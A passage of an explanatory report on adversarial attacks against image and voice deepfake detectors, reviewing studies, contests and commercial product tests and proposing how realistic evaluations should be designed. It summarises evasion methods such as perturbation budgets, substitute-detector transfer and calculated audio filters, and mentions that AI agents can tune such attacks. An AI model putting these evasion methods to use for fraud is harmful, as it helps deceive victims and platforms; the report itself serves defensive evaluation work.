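The direct attack shows that the published D³ is less robust than its accuracy on the existing attack set suggested. That accuracy was close to the one it reached on unaltered images in the other study. But nobody had designed the images in the existing set to fool D³, so it could have done well on them either because it was hard to fool or because the attack was aimed at something else. For the same reason, the 97.15% doesn't show how the hardened version would do under a direct attack.

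The two tests differ in the attacker's knowledge and in the kind of change made, since one changes the content of the picture and the other adds noise. Shahjahan and colleagues consider noise the smaller threat because it damages the image. They compared groups of real and generated images with a statistical measure of realism, and the noise-altered images of the RAID benchmark scored more than three times worse than images from the 2024 collection. But RAID includes noise budgets up to 32/255, four times that of the direct attack on D³. The changes Shahjahan and colleagues made to D³ raised its average precision on RAID only slightly, from 0.857 to 0.8725. Average precision is a ranking measure on which 1 is perfect.

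The researchers made one preliminary attack on their own defence. They adjusted fakes to match the kurtosis of real images in each frequency band, which lowered the improved frequency detector's recall by about 30%, compared with 9.8% to 27.8% under the existing attacks. They say this result needs more experiments. They didn't try a redesigned attack on the hardened D³.

### Cleaning files and flagging attacks

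Another approach is to process the file before passing it to an unchanged detector. Blurring or compressing an image may erase an attacker's change. But an attacker who knows about this step can include it when calculating the change, as in the JPEG example from the section on adaptive tests.

*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* uses cleaning to flag attacked files instead. The team's method applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and compares the detector's raw scores before and after:

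signal = |f(T(x)) − f(x)|

Here T is the filter and f is the raw score. If an attack relies on a fragile pattern of pixels, the filter destroys that pattern and the score changes sharply. With one simple CLIP-based detector, the average shift was about 31 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones.

The team compared six detectors built on the same CLIP network, and only EFFORT gave a useful signal on attacked images from every source. Its AUC for telling attacked from unattacked files was 0.98 on the team's own attacked images and between 0.81 and 0.89 on three other groups of images. The 0.98 comes from an especially favourable case, because EFFORT was one of the twelve detectors the team had attacked to make those images.

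Compression weakened the signal. For attacked face swaps, the AUC was 0.85 at a JPEG quality of 95, 0.69 at 80 and 0.47 at 70, which is no better than guessing. In the upload tests by Dell'Anna and colleagues, Facebook sometimes compressed images to a quality below 70, so the method would fail on some shared images.

An earlier version of the idea measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of ordinary images. In a trial with 100 images per category, it separated attacked images from ordinary ones perfectly. But it flagged none of the 24,404 images in the full competition set and missed all 1,002 of the team's own attacked images. The small trial was misleading because the full set was more varied, which changed the scale of the distances, so the trial's threshold no longer worked.

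The team never attacked the median-filter method. They acknowledge that someone who prepared an image against EFFORT could plausibly evade both the detector and the flag. Such an attacker would look for a change that lowers the score both before and after filtering. The attacks that average over random resizing and blur already do something similar.

### Declining to judge

Hashmi and colleagues instead conclude from the failure of D³ and five other detectors that a detector gives attackers a boundary to cross if it must call every file real or fake. They propose the certification method from the theory section, which gives no verdict on images that a known generator can reproduce closely. It compares each image with the generator's best copy using four measures of similarity and combines the results into an index that is high when the copy is poor.

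The researchers designed an attack specifically for this defence. The attacker generates 100 images from one text description, keeps the one with the highest index and then changes it by up to 8/255 to raise the index further. The best of the 100 images had an index of 0.0148, which the attack raised to 0.0154. Both values were below the threshold for a certificate, which was 0.0365, or 0.038 after the researchers tightened it to allow for attacks.

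This is the only defence in this section whose designers tested the finished system against a complete attack built for it, but the test used only one description of one scene and one generator. The attack also relied on an approximation of the copying process to calculate its changes, so the index may have risen only slightly because the approximation was poor. A run with a much larger budget would have helped to show whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak, but the paper does not report one. The researchers concede that an attacker with unlimited resources would defeat the method.

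The larger drawback is that the system rarely gives an answer. At the thresholds for generators from 2024, it certifies only 1.8% to 2.6% of the Reddit photographs, and it may also certify up to 1% of generated images. If it does certify 1% of generated images, and the two kinds of image are equally common, about 65% to 72% of the certified images would be real.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that a defence doesn't have to stop everyone. Many people who spread fakes have little skill or patience, like the student who used an unaltered face for his invented candidate. Adversarial training protected detectors well against attacks prepared using their earlier versions, so an attacker who reuses old files or software would have to prepare a new attack.

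The strength of this reply depends on how many fakes are attacked, because a hardened detector may catch fewer ordinary ones. The formula from the section on full access gives the overall detection rate as (1 − q)·d + q·a, where q is the share of fakes that are attacked, d is the detection rate on ordinary fakes, and a is the rate on attacked ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the original UnivFD catches 65.9% of ordinary fakes and 0% of attacked ones, while the version hardened at 4/255 catches 54.4% and 29.7%.

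| Share of fakes attacked | Original UnivFD | Hardened at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.9% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 59.3% | 51.9% |
| 28% | 47.4% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 33.0% | 42.1% |

By a rough estimate, the hardened version is better only if attackers have altered more than about 28% of the fakes. The true break-even point could be lower, because the researchers also attacked the real images, which makes it harder to catch fakes at a fixed false-alarm rate. But an attack redesigned for the hardened version would probably reduce the 29.7% and so raise the break-even point. If that attack got every fake through, the hardened version would be worse unless attackers had altered all the fakes.

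Attacks may also be easier than they seem. One skilled person can find a new attack and share the software, or share a single noise pattern like those Neekhara and colleagues calculated for videos. AI agents can already choose and tune attacks on deepfake detectors, which reduces the skill required. For defenders, training the hardened D³ took more than two weeks on a high-end processor, while the direct attack on the published version needed no new training.

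Making attacks harder is still worthwhile where the attacker gains little from each fake or risks a ban with each failed attempt. It helps less for a bank that checks customers' faces by video, because a single success may gain the attacker enough to justify weeks of preparation.

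## Competitions and field tests of deployed detectors

In most of the experiments so far, one team picked the detectors, the test files and the attacks. Competitions divide that work between organisers and entrants, and the organisers hide some of the material until the entrants have finished. People who test a commercial product have even less control, because they see only its outputs and the company can change it at any time.

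### Hidden test videos

The Deepfake Detection Challenge ended in 2020, and Neekhara and colleagues later attacked its leading entries. Entrants could check their detectors on a public test set, and the organisers then ran the finished detectors on videos that no entrant had seen. The best entries did markedly worse on the unseen videos, although nobody had altered them to fool a particular detector.

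Scoring detectors on hidden videos removes the lucky gain a team gets from picking its best version on public ones. Suppose a team tests 100 versions of a detector on 1,000 public videos, and each version would classify 80% of videos correctly in the long run. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.3 percentage points, so the best version will typically score about 83%. On new videos it falls back to about 80%. In practice the gain is smaller, because similar versions make similar errors. A much wider gap between public and hidden scores means that the hidden videos also differ in kind from the public ones.

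### Attacks in a voice-detection contest

ASVspoof is a series of contests in detecting fake speech, usually for speaker verification, where a system checks whether a caller's voice belongs to the person they claim to be. A detector runs beside this system and rejects synthetic speech, so a cloned voice has to get past both.

The fifth contest, held in 2024, included attacks from the start. According to the organisers' overview, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), they made fakes with current speech generators and optimised them to fool substitute versions of both systems. The evaluation covered 16 attacks that entrants had not seen, each under 12 conditions, including MP3 compression, phone formats and a real Bluetooth device.

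The 16 attacks include two kinds of calculated filter. *Malafide* (2023) describes one that targets the detector. A filter replaces each sample x(t) of a recording with a weighted sum of nearby samples:

y(t) = Σ wₖ · x(t − k)

The attacker calculates the weights w of a filter so that a detector accepts the filtered speech. With 257 weights and full access to the detector, the attacker raised the combined equal error rate of the detector and the speaker verification system to 11.2% for AASIST, 7.0% for RawNet2, and only 1.6% for a detector built on a large pretrained speech model. The pretrained detector also resisted filters calculated on the other two, while RawNet2 was vulnerable to all the filters. Filters with many more weights distorted the voice so much that the verification system no longer accepted it, so having to pass both checks limits the attacker.

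*Malacopula* (2024) introduced the other filter, which makes a cloned voice more likely to pass speaker verification. It does not target the detector, and AASIST still caught the filtered speech in controlled tests. A detector that catches speech processed with either filter has therefore withstood only one attack aimed at detectors.

Most entrants beat the organisers' baseline detectors, some by a wide margin, though all the baselines had been among the best detectors of recent years. The organisers also found that many scores were poorly calibrated, so a detector could rank recordings well and still misclassify some at its threshold.

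Later detectors do much better. The company Neural Defend reports in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) that its detector caught 15 of the 16 attacks, including both filters, at least 99.9% of the time. The exception was YourTTS, an ordinary speech generator. The organisers had prepared the filters about two years earlier, without access to this detector. The result shows that the detector resists old attacks, but an adaptive test would calculate a new filter against it.

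### Twelve voice detectors compared

Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025) compared attacks on twelve voice detectors in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*. Six of the detectors analyse the sound wave directly, and six analyse a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time. The researchers trained them all on three datasets and tested them on five, including the ASVspoof 5 data. The table shows the mean AUC over the five datasets:

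| Change to the recordings | Sound-wave detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Shifting the pitch | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Median filter | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Random noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Fewer loudness levels | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| FGSM (one-step attack) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PGD (many-step attack) | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| C&W (seeks the smallest change) | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool (seeks the smallest change) | 0.55 | 0.37 |

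Random noise alone brought both groups of detectors close to chance. By the test from the section on adaptive attacks, these detectors are fragile to disturbances in general, so the lowest scores are weaker evidence about attackers than they seem. PGD still did far more damage than noise to the sound-wave detectors.

The detectors also performed poorly on the ASVspoof 5 data before any attack, with a mean AUC of 0.58 for the sound-wave detectors and 0.62 for the others. An attack on these recordings therefore has little accuracy left to reduce. Uddin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the detectors generalise well to unfamiliar datasets.

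Some of the spectrogram figures can't be right. One entry for pitch shifting pairs an AUC of 0.54 with an equal error rate of 0.23. At that error rate, the detector catches 77% of fakes with 23% false alarms, and it catches at least as many at any higher false-alarm rate. The AUC must therefore be at least 0.77 × 0.77, or 0.59. Several other entries have the same problem, so the sound-wave column is safer to rely on.

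It is also unclear how the damaging recordings sounded. The researchers measured sound quality only at mild settings, with a one-step attack of size 0.001, but their detection tests used sizes up to 0.2.

They then retrained the four best detectors on attacked recordings. The mean AUC was 0.76 for the two sound-wave detectors and 0.83 for the two spectrogram detectors, about 0.05 below their results on unaltered speech before the retraining. The paper doesn't state whether the researchers recalculated the attacks for the retrained detectors. The previous section showed that recalculating them can decide the outcome.

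### A contest for attackers

The 2025 contest "Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors" asked teams to alter 1,403 AI-generated images so that four detectors would classify them as real. Teams could examine two of the detectors, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, while the organisers kept the other two hidden until the final scoring. Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025) describe the rules and their third-place entry in *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025*.

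The score rewarded both deception and fidelity:

score = Σ SSIM(original, altered) · 1[the detector accepts the altered image]

The sum runs over all images and all four detectors. SSIM, the structural similarity measure from the first section, equals 1 for an unchanged image, so the highest possible score was 4 × 1,403 = 5,612.

Göller and colleagues knew that the hidden detectors might differ in type from the two known ones, so they trained two substitutes, one of them a ViT-B16, a common transformer. They calculated their changes using the substitutes and the known detectors together. One hidden detector turned out to be a ViT-B16 as well, and the other was a DenseNet-121 that analysed frequency strengths instead of pixels.

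| Detector | Available to the teams | Altered images accepted as real |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | 98.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | yes | 98.0% |
| ViT-B16 | no | 3.2% |
| DenseNet-121 on frequencies | no | 3.9% |

The team scored 2,589 of a possible 2,806 points on the two known detectors but only 90 points on the two hidden ones. Some of those 90 points may not be due to the attack, because the hidden detectors may have missed a few of the fakes before anyone altered them.

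Guessing the right type of network therefore helped very little. Göller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, since the hidden detectors had also been trained on an additional collection of real faces. Their result is far below the 54.7% to 97.6% that Eddoubi and colleagues measured with six substitutes, but those percentages are relative falls in AUC, measured under a fixed budget of 16/255 with no reward for smaller changes.

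The scoring rule probably explains part of the difference. The team made very faint changes to the 710 small images, with an average SSIM of 0.997, and only 5 of them passed the hidden ViT-B16. It made larger changes to the 693 bigger images, with an average SSIM of 0.87, and 40 of those passed. Under the rule, an image with an SSIM of 0.87 that fools two detectors earns 1.74 points, while a more heavily altered one with an SSIM of 0.6 earns 2.4 if it fools all four. A team that can't test the hidden detectors doesn't know whether the heavier change would raise its score. Offenders face the same uncertainty about detectors, but no scoring rule penalizes them for visible noise.

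### Attacks on commercial detectors

Mavali and colleagues tried their strongest attack, which combines several substitute detectors with random resizing, on a commercial detector from Hive. They used their four open detectors as the substitutes and submitted the images through Hive's free web page. Because the page limits how many files each user can check, they tested only 200 images, 100 from Synthbuster and 100 from Chameleon. They altered both real and fake images.

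| Result | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, Synthbuster | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.738 |
| AUC, Chameleon | 0.978 | 0.833 | 0.794 |
| AUC, average | 0.989 | 0.868 | 0.766 |
| Fakes caught at 5% false alarms, average | 99% | 62% | 30% |

Hive's detector held up much better than the open detectors, whose AUC the same kind of attack had reduced to 0.000, but this doesn't show that Hive had hardened it. All four open detectors had learned from fakes made by the same generator, so they were good substitutes for one another, and Hive's detector probably resembles them less. The attack also didn't use Hive's answers to refine its changes. Hive confirmed the findings after the researchers reported them.

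On the Chameleon images, Hive's detector unexpectedly caught more altered fakes when the attack budget increased. At Hive's recommended threshold of 0.9, it caught 72% of them at 4/255 and 82% at 8/255, but its false-alarm rate on altered photographs also rose, from 18% to about 31%. Mavali and colleagues suggest that strong noise on these high-resolution images itself looks like a trace of AI generation, which would explain both increases.

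An attacker with a budget of 8/255 may also submit the version made at 4/255, so Hive's worst-case detection rate at 8/255 can't be higher than 72%. The attack was weaker at the larger budget, where Hive detected 82%, and a test of that budget alone would have overstated Hive's robustness. The larger change worked better, however, for someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph. Adding random noise of the same size to the photographs would have shown how much of the rise in false alarms came from the attack's calculations and how much from noise alone.

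The difference between the two budgets on Chameleon may be due to chance because the sample is so small. If half of the Chameleon images were fakes, as in the researchers' main test, the recovery from 72% to 82% amounts to five images. Even if only those five verdicts changed, all five would change in the same direction by chance about one time in sixteen. With 50 fakes and 50 photographs, an AUC near 0.8 also has a margin of error of about 0.09. The drop in the average AUC from 0.989 to 0.766 is far too large to be chance.

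Eddoubi and colleagues ran a smaller test with images from RAID, their collection of attacked images. They gave Hive and another commercial detector, Sightengine, 50 real images and 50 fakes, each fake in an unaltered and an attacked version:

| Detector | Real images accepted | Unaltered fakes caught | Attacked fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 100% | 66% | 0% |
| Hive | 100% | 60% | 44% |

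Sightengine detected none of the 50 attacked images. Its average fake score on them was 0.01, so a slightly lower threshold would not have helped. With so few images, its true detection rate on such fakes could still be as high as about 6%. In a separate example, the researchers altered an AI-generated picture that had spread on social media in 2023 and affected the stock market. Sightengine classified the original as fake with 70% confidence and the altered version as real with 91% confidence. The researchers had computed the alteration using a single open detector.

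Hive's result also depends heavily on how success is defined. Hive misjudged 56% of the fakes after the attack, but it had already misjudged 40% of them before. Assuming it still missed all of those afterward, the attack flipped 8 of the 30 fakes that Hive had caught, or 27%. Eddoubi and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary.

### Fakes that people have already shared

Other studies test detectors on files from the internet without attacking the detectors. Deepfake-Eval-2024, whose results for open-source detectors appear in the first section, also tested commercial products. According to *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), these products were markedly less accurate than their vendors claimed.

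In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political fakes, using 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political incidents between 2018 and September 2025, most of them from the United States. Ten hired annotators labelled each item as real, fake or uncertain. Specialists in political deepfakes then used fact-checks and background knowledge to review the doubtful cases and every item that any annotator had called real.

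The researchers used all detectors as released, without further training, in the way an ordinary user would. The table shows the best AUC in each group:

| Group | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 12 academic detectors | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| 3 detectors from a US government programme | 0.572 | 0.660 |
| Commercial detectors (9 for images, 3 for videos) | 0.962 | 0.780 |
| 4 paid general-purpose AI models | 0.966 | 0.853 |
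| 6 free general-purpose AI models | 0.744 | 0.518 |

The paid AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were not trained specifically for this task, and Lin and colleagues suggest that they did well partly because they can search the web. A model that finds a fact-check of a famous fake hasn't detected anything in the picture, and searching would not help it with a fake that nobody has discussed yet.

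Accuracy is misleading on this collection because most of it is fake. One free model labeled every image fake and was correct 86.2% of the time. Only four of the nine commercial image detectors beat that figure, and none of the three video detectors beat the 81.5% accuracy of labeling every video fake. Several vendors claimed accuracy above 98% or 99%, yet four of the tested products scored below 65%.

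The overall figures also don't show that the detectors erred in opposite directions. The reported percentages imply that Hive's video detector missed 93 of 141 fakes and wrongly flagged 3 of 32 real videos. Contrary to these numbers, the paper's text describes Hive as too quick to call real videos fake. A competitor, AI or Not, missed only 24 fakes but flagged 19 of the 32 real videos. The totals of 141 fake and 32 real videos differ slightly from the paper's description of the dataset, which lists 146 fake and 27 real.

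Lin and colleagues counted memes, cartoons and simple Photoshop edits as fake, a broader category than most detectors are designed to find. A detector that looks for traces of an AI generator can therefore be marked wrong when it correctly finds none. One product, Incode, is for identity checks and rejects pictures without a large enough face.

They also compressed, blurred, recoloured and rotated the files. The AUC of most academic and government detectors stayed within about 10% of its earlier value. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the files had already passed through social media and further processing had little left to remove.

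VendorBench-100 has a narrower and harder set of images. Deshmukh and colleagues picked 100 by hand, 79 fake and 21 real, to cover cases that trouble detectors, such as small AI edits to real photographs and still frames from AI video generators. They call the set "adversarial", but the images contain no changes computed to fool a detector. Seventy-eight of the images are at most 256 pixels on the longer side.

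They ranked 36 systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which rewards a system only if it does well on both real and fake images:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of fakes caught, FN the number missed, TN the number of real images accepted and FP the number wrongly flagged. A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, while one that calls every image fake has an MCC of 0, despite being 79% accurate on this collection. Hive caught 24 of the 79 fakes and flagged none of the 21 real images, so its MCC is (24 × 21) / √(24 × 79 × 21 × 76), or 0.29.

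The commercial detectors had a median AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.632 for seven general-purpose AI models and 0.566 for 24 open-source detectors. Neural Defend's image detector came first with an MCC of 0.876. It missed one fake and wrongly flagged 3 of the 21 real images. Several systems had high AUCs but missed most fakes at the default threshold of 0.5. TruthScan, for example, had an AUC of 0.923 but caught only 35% of the fakes.

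The sample of real images is too small to measure the false-alarm rate. A detector that flags none of the 21 could still have a true rate of up to about 13%, which would make it unusable on a platform where almost every upload is genuine.

These field tests show that detectors often lose a great deal of accuracy on new material. They can't separate the causes, since the files differ from older benchmarks in their generators, compression and kinds of manipulation all at once. They also don't measure resistance to attack, because they don't compare a file with an attacked version of itself. DRCT ranked highest among the open-source detectors in VendorBench-100, with an AUC of 0.866, but two detectors of this type had an AUC of 0.000 in the attack experiments by Mavali and colleagues.

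### One product in four tests

Hive's image detector appears in four of these studies, so its results show how much a score depends on the test. The table covers only images that nobody had attacked:

| Study | Number of fakes | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mavali and colleagues | about 100 | 99% | 5%, fixed by the testers |
| Lin and colleagues | 200 | 81.5% | 1 of 32 |
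| Eddoubi and colleagues | 50 | 60% | 0 of 50 |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | 79 | 30% | 0 of 21 |

The thresholds explain part of the spread. Mavali and colleagues calculated the 99% with a threshold fitted to the test images, while Deshmukh and colleagues used 0.5. Hive's AUC in the latter test was 0.900, so a lower threshold would have caught more fakes. The tests also used images of different sizes and origins, and Hive may have updated its detector between them.

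Without any attack, the detection rate ranged from 30% to 99%, a span as wide as the drop that Mavali and colleagues caused by attacking one set of images at 8/255. Hive caught a larger share of the attacked fakes in RAID (44%) than of the unattacked fakes in VendorBench-100 (30%). Measuring the effect of an attack therefore requires testing the same images with and without it, at a fixed threshold.

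### What offenders do

The best-known deepfake frauds did not test a detector against an attacker. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* describes three cases from a paper by researchers at Canada's Vector Institute. In 2019, criminals cloned a chief executive's voice and persuaded a manager at a British energy firm to transfer €220,000. A follow-up call aroused suspicion. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised transfers of $25.5 million after a video conference with several fake colleagues, and the company discovered the fraud weeks later while reconciling its accounts. An attempt at Ferrari failed because the targeted executive asked a personal question that only the real chief executive could have answered.

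Automated detection played no part in any of the three outcomes, so these cases don't show that detectors fail when used. They are also a biased sample, because fakes that a detector blocks at upload rarely make the news and frauds that nobody notices go unreported.

More common crimes follow the same pattern. Mavali and colleagues note that the FBI attributed nearly $893 million in losses reported in 2025 to complaints involving AI. The FBI lists fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and realistic videos of public figures or relatives. If the victim has no detector, the offender gains nothing by calculating a change to the file that would fool one.

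That is the main argument for expecting few offenders to compute gradients, and the test results strengthen it. Hive caught 30% of fakes in VendorBench-100. At that rate, someone who uploads different unaltered fakes needs about 1.4 attempts on average to get one through, so computing an attack would be wasted effort. Neural Defend's detector caught 77 of 78 fakes. At that rate, the average is 78 attempts if the results are independent, and preparing one alteration that evades the detector may take less effort.

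The share of fakes altered to evade detectors therefore probably depends on how good detectors are and how much offenders lose when they are caught. Even if such attacks are rare while detectors are weak or absent, they may become more common once a platform or a bank relies on a strong one. They are most likely to appear first in identity checks, because offenders have to get past an automated system to reach the money.

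Existing collections of circulating fakes can't show how common such attacks are. Lin and colleagues labelled each file real or fake based on its content and source, and a small change calculated to fool a detector affects neither. If any of their images had been altered this way, the test would have recorded only another missed fake.

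## What a realistic evaluation would test and report

Published detector tests are hard to compare because testers often change the files, the threshold and the attack at once. A realistic evaluation runs the same files through every condition at one fixed threshold, so that the tester can trace each drop in the detection rate to a single cause.

### Before the first attack

The tester first writes down what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the detector, how much of a file they can change and how many times they can try. The answers depend on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues point out that protecting a private spam filter from real attackers calls for a very different test from finding the worst case for a self-driving car. A platform with a private detector and an upload limit can assume the attacker has substitute detectors and a few attempts, while a laboratory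 that publishes its detector has to assume the attacker has full access to it.

The tester then sets the threshold on real files that appear nowhere else in the test and keeps it fixed, because the operator of a deployed detector can't adjust the threshold to an attack that nobody has noticed. The real files should come from the setting where the detector will be used, since a threshold that suits one collection can give far more false alarms on another (see the first section).

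The number of real files used to set the threshold also matters. If the tester picks the threshold that flags 5% of n real files, the false-alarm rate on new files of the same kind has a standard deviation of about √(0.05 × 0.95 / n). With 250 files, this is 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be from 2% to 8%. With 10,000 files, it would probably be between 4.6% and 5.4%.

Mamede and colleagues chose the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real files accepted. This rule is sensible for comparing detectors, but it weights both shares equally. On a platform where 99% of uploads are genuine, a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate affects 99 times as many files as a one-point fall in the detection rate. When choosing a threshold, the operator should therefore start from the number of false alarms its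 staff can handle.

### Attacker knowledge and post-processing

The main test is a grid with a row for each kind of attacker and a column for each treatment of the files: none, the platform's usual resizing and compression, and the heavier damage from repeated sharing.

| Row of the grid | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No attack | losses from unfamiliar generators and processing alone |
| Random noise of the same size as the attack | fragility to any disturbance |
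| Substitutes unlike the detector | an attacker who knows little |
| Substitutes with the same network, pretraining or training data | an attacker who has guessed well |
| Queries, up to a stated limit | an attacker who sees verdicts or scores |
| Full access | the worst case that the tester can find |

Attackers can prepare for processing, so the tester should calculate each attack through it, for example by averaging over random resizing and compression.

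A single substitute isn't enough, because the result depends on how closely the substitute resembles the detector (see the section on limited access). Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with one as similar to the detector as possible, trained on the same data. If the detector includes an added defence, the same network without that defence is a good candidate. They also suggest trying a hardened network and attacking several substitutes at once.

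For each row, the tester should report the average success rate, the per-image worst case, and the number of versions of each image that the worst case covers. A worst case over 80 versions describes an attacker who can see up to 80 verdicts. If a platform blocks accounts after five flagged uploads, the share of fakes that pass within five attempts is more useful.

### Size and kind of change

An evaluation needs to test several perturbation budgets, starting at 1/255 or 2/255, because many detectors already fail completely at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues suggest using the mean or median size of the smallest changes that fool the detector as a single summary figure. Any file that fools the detector at 4/255 should also count as fooling it at 8/255.

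An evaluation should report image-quality measures with each perturbation budget. Mavali and colleagues combined five such measures into a score from 0 to 100, with 100 the most similar to the original. At the same budget of 8/255, their query attack scored 82 and their strongest attack scored 41.

An evaluation should attack fakes and real files separately, because disguising a fake and making a real file look fake are different threats. It should report the share of attacked fakes that the detector still catches and the share of attacked real files that it wrongly flags as fake, both at the fixed threshold.

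A pixel budget ε can't limit attackers who recolour a picture or adjust the generator itself, as Abdullah and colleagues did (see the section on hardened detectors). For these attacks, the tester has to show instead that people still find the picture realistic and that it still depicts what the attacker wanted. The test also needs ordinary pictures from the same generator as a control, in case the detector fails only because it is unfamiliar with that generator.

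### An illustrative example: one million uploads

Suppose a platform receives one million images, of which 1% are fake, and its detector flags 5% of real images. The table uses the average detection rates that Mavali and colleagues measured for four open detectors. The last row assumes that attackers have altered every fake.

| Condition | Detection rate | Fakes caught (of 10,000) | Real images flagged (of 990,000) | Share of flags that are correct |
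|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 59.7% | 5,970 | 49,500 | 10.8% |
| Moderate processing | 48.5% | 4,850 | 49,500 | 8.9% |
| Heavy processing | 34.8% | 3,480 | 49,500 | 6.6% |
| Strongest attack, no processing | 0.0% | almost none | 49,500 | almost none |

Even without processing or an attack, about nine flags in ten are wrong. At one minute per flag, reviewing the 55,470 flags in the first row would take about 925 hours. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.6%, but the stricter threshold required would also make the detector miss more fakes.

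The images that the detector doesn't flag matter too. In the first row, 0.43% of the 944,530 unflagged images are fake, compared with 1% of all uploads, so an unflagged image is somewhat more trustworthy than a random upload. Under the attack, 1.05% of the unflagged images are fake, so an unflagged image is no more trustworthy than a random upload.

The real figures on a platform could be worse. Mavali and colleagues reported each rate at 5% false alarms in that condition, which implies a new threshold each time, whereas a deployed system would keep its old one. If processing raised the false-alarm rate to 20%, the detector would flag 198,000 real images, and at most 4.8% of its flags could be correct even if it caught every fake. Processing can also make detectors miss fakes, as with the two that accepted almost every image after a real upload (see the section on post-processing).

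The 0.0% may be slightly lower than a platform would see, because the researchers also attacked the real images, which makes the threshold stricter. But they measured accuracy under the same attack at a fixed threshold of 0.5 too, on equal numbers of real and fake images. It was 1.1%, so the detectors caught at most 2.2% of the fakes, and that many only if they misclassified every real image. After moderate processing, accuracy was 10.2%, so the detectors caught at most 20.4% of the attacked fakes.

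### Why passing a prepared attack proves little

Running an existing set of attacked files through a detector is much easier than designing a new attack, but it gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because each prepared file is just one of the versions that the budget permits. A detector that classifies 30% of the files correctly has a robust accuracy of at most 30% on them, but one that classifies 95% correctly could have a robust accuracy anywhere from 0% to 95%.

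Suppose 10 out of 100 detectors are robust, and all 10 pass the prepared test, as do 20% of the 90 fragile ones. Then 28 detectors pass, of which only 10 (36%) are robust, and every detector that fails is fragile. If all 10 robust detectors also pass an adaptive test but only 2% of the fragile ones do, about 85% of those that pass are robust.

Eddoubi and colleagues designed RAID as a screen of this kind because a full analysis takes considerable effort and skill. They note that a detector could pass and still be vulnerable to a direct attack or to changes prepared on a different mix of substitute detectors. Developers can also train a detector on the published attack, which may leave it weak against other attacks (see the section on hardened detectors).

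A realistic evaluation would also compare a detector's results on attacked and unaltered files. Before retraining, three published detectors had AUCs of only 0.45, 0.46 and 0.68 on RAID's unaltered images. Such detectors would also do badly on the attacked images, but this would show little about the attack's effect.

### Uncertainty and retesting

A perfect result on a small test is weak evidence of a low error rate. If a detector's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent files is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is still 5% when p is about 3/n, so error rates up to that size remain plausible. To support a claim of fewer than 0.1% false alarms, a test therefore needs about 3,000 real files with no false alarms. NIST, the US standards agency, gives 0.01% as an example of a false-alarm limit in its 2024 report on synthetic content, which would require about 30,000 files.

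These formulas assume that the files are independent, but frames from one video or several altered copies of one picture aren't. Comparisons between detectors have the same problem. Mamede and colleagues studied 3,540 pairs of substitute and target, but each of their 60 detectors appeared in 118 of them. They calculated confidence intervals by leaving out one detector at a time and measuring how much the result changed. They also corrected for running 19 statistical tests, since some could otherwise look significant by chance.

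Every result applies to one version of a detector on one date. After an update, the tester should first run the old attacked files as a quick screen, then recalculate the attacks for the new version. The tester should also retest when the platform changes its compression. Published accuracy figures can go out of date even when the detector stays the same. Carlini and colleagues advise that if a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, other researchers should cite the 80%.

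### What a paper should do and what a buyer should ask for

A detector's designers have full access to it, so they have little excuse for leaving out a full-access attack. Buyers usually lack that access, but they can test the running product on their own files.

| Step | Minimum for a paper | What a buyer or platform should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | a written goal, level of knowledge and budget | a description of the offenders it expects, with its own upload limits |
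| Threshold | fixed on separate real files | fixed on its own genuine files, at a false-alarm rate its staff can handle |
| Knowledge | full access and several substitutes | queries to the running product, and full access for an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement |
| Processing | the same files with and without simulated processing | files that have been through its own upload system |
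| Attacks | an attack designed for the final detector, and random noise | the same, plus content-altering attacks by people who didn't build the detector |
| Results | separate results for fakes and real files, per-image worst case, several budgets with quality measures, confidence intervals | the same, plus the expected number of flags per day and the share that will be correct |
| Afterwards | published code and settings | a retest after every update, with version numbers in the results |

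If people will review the flags, the buyer should also test the reviewers. NIST suggests measuring how well people classify files with the tool's help, perhaps compared with people working without it, and how long they take.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST advises that tests are most informative when the data resemble the files a detector will encounter in use. These include compressed and resized files, output from generators that were absent from the training data, and content designed to fool detectors. NIST doesn't specify that whoever designs the deceptive content should first study the finished detector. It also acknowledges that building data to meet all these criteria is still difficult, even for narrow uses.

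In Europe, the main guidance is the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. The Commission says the Code is voluntary and that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. The legal duties it helps companies meet have applied since 2 August 2026.

The Code mainly concerns the marks that AI companies put in their own output, such as watermarks and signed metadata, and the tools that read them. Forensic detectors, which work without such marks, are optional. The drafters did not consider them "mature enough" to meet the legal quality requirements. Companies that offer one may restrict its results to verified experts.

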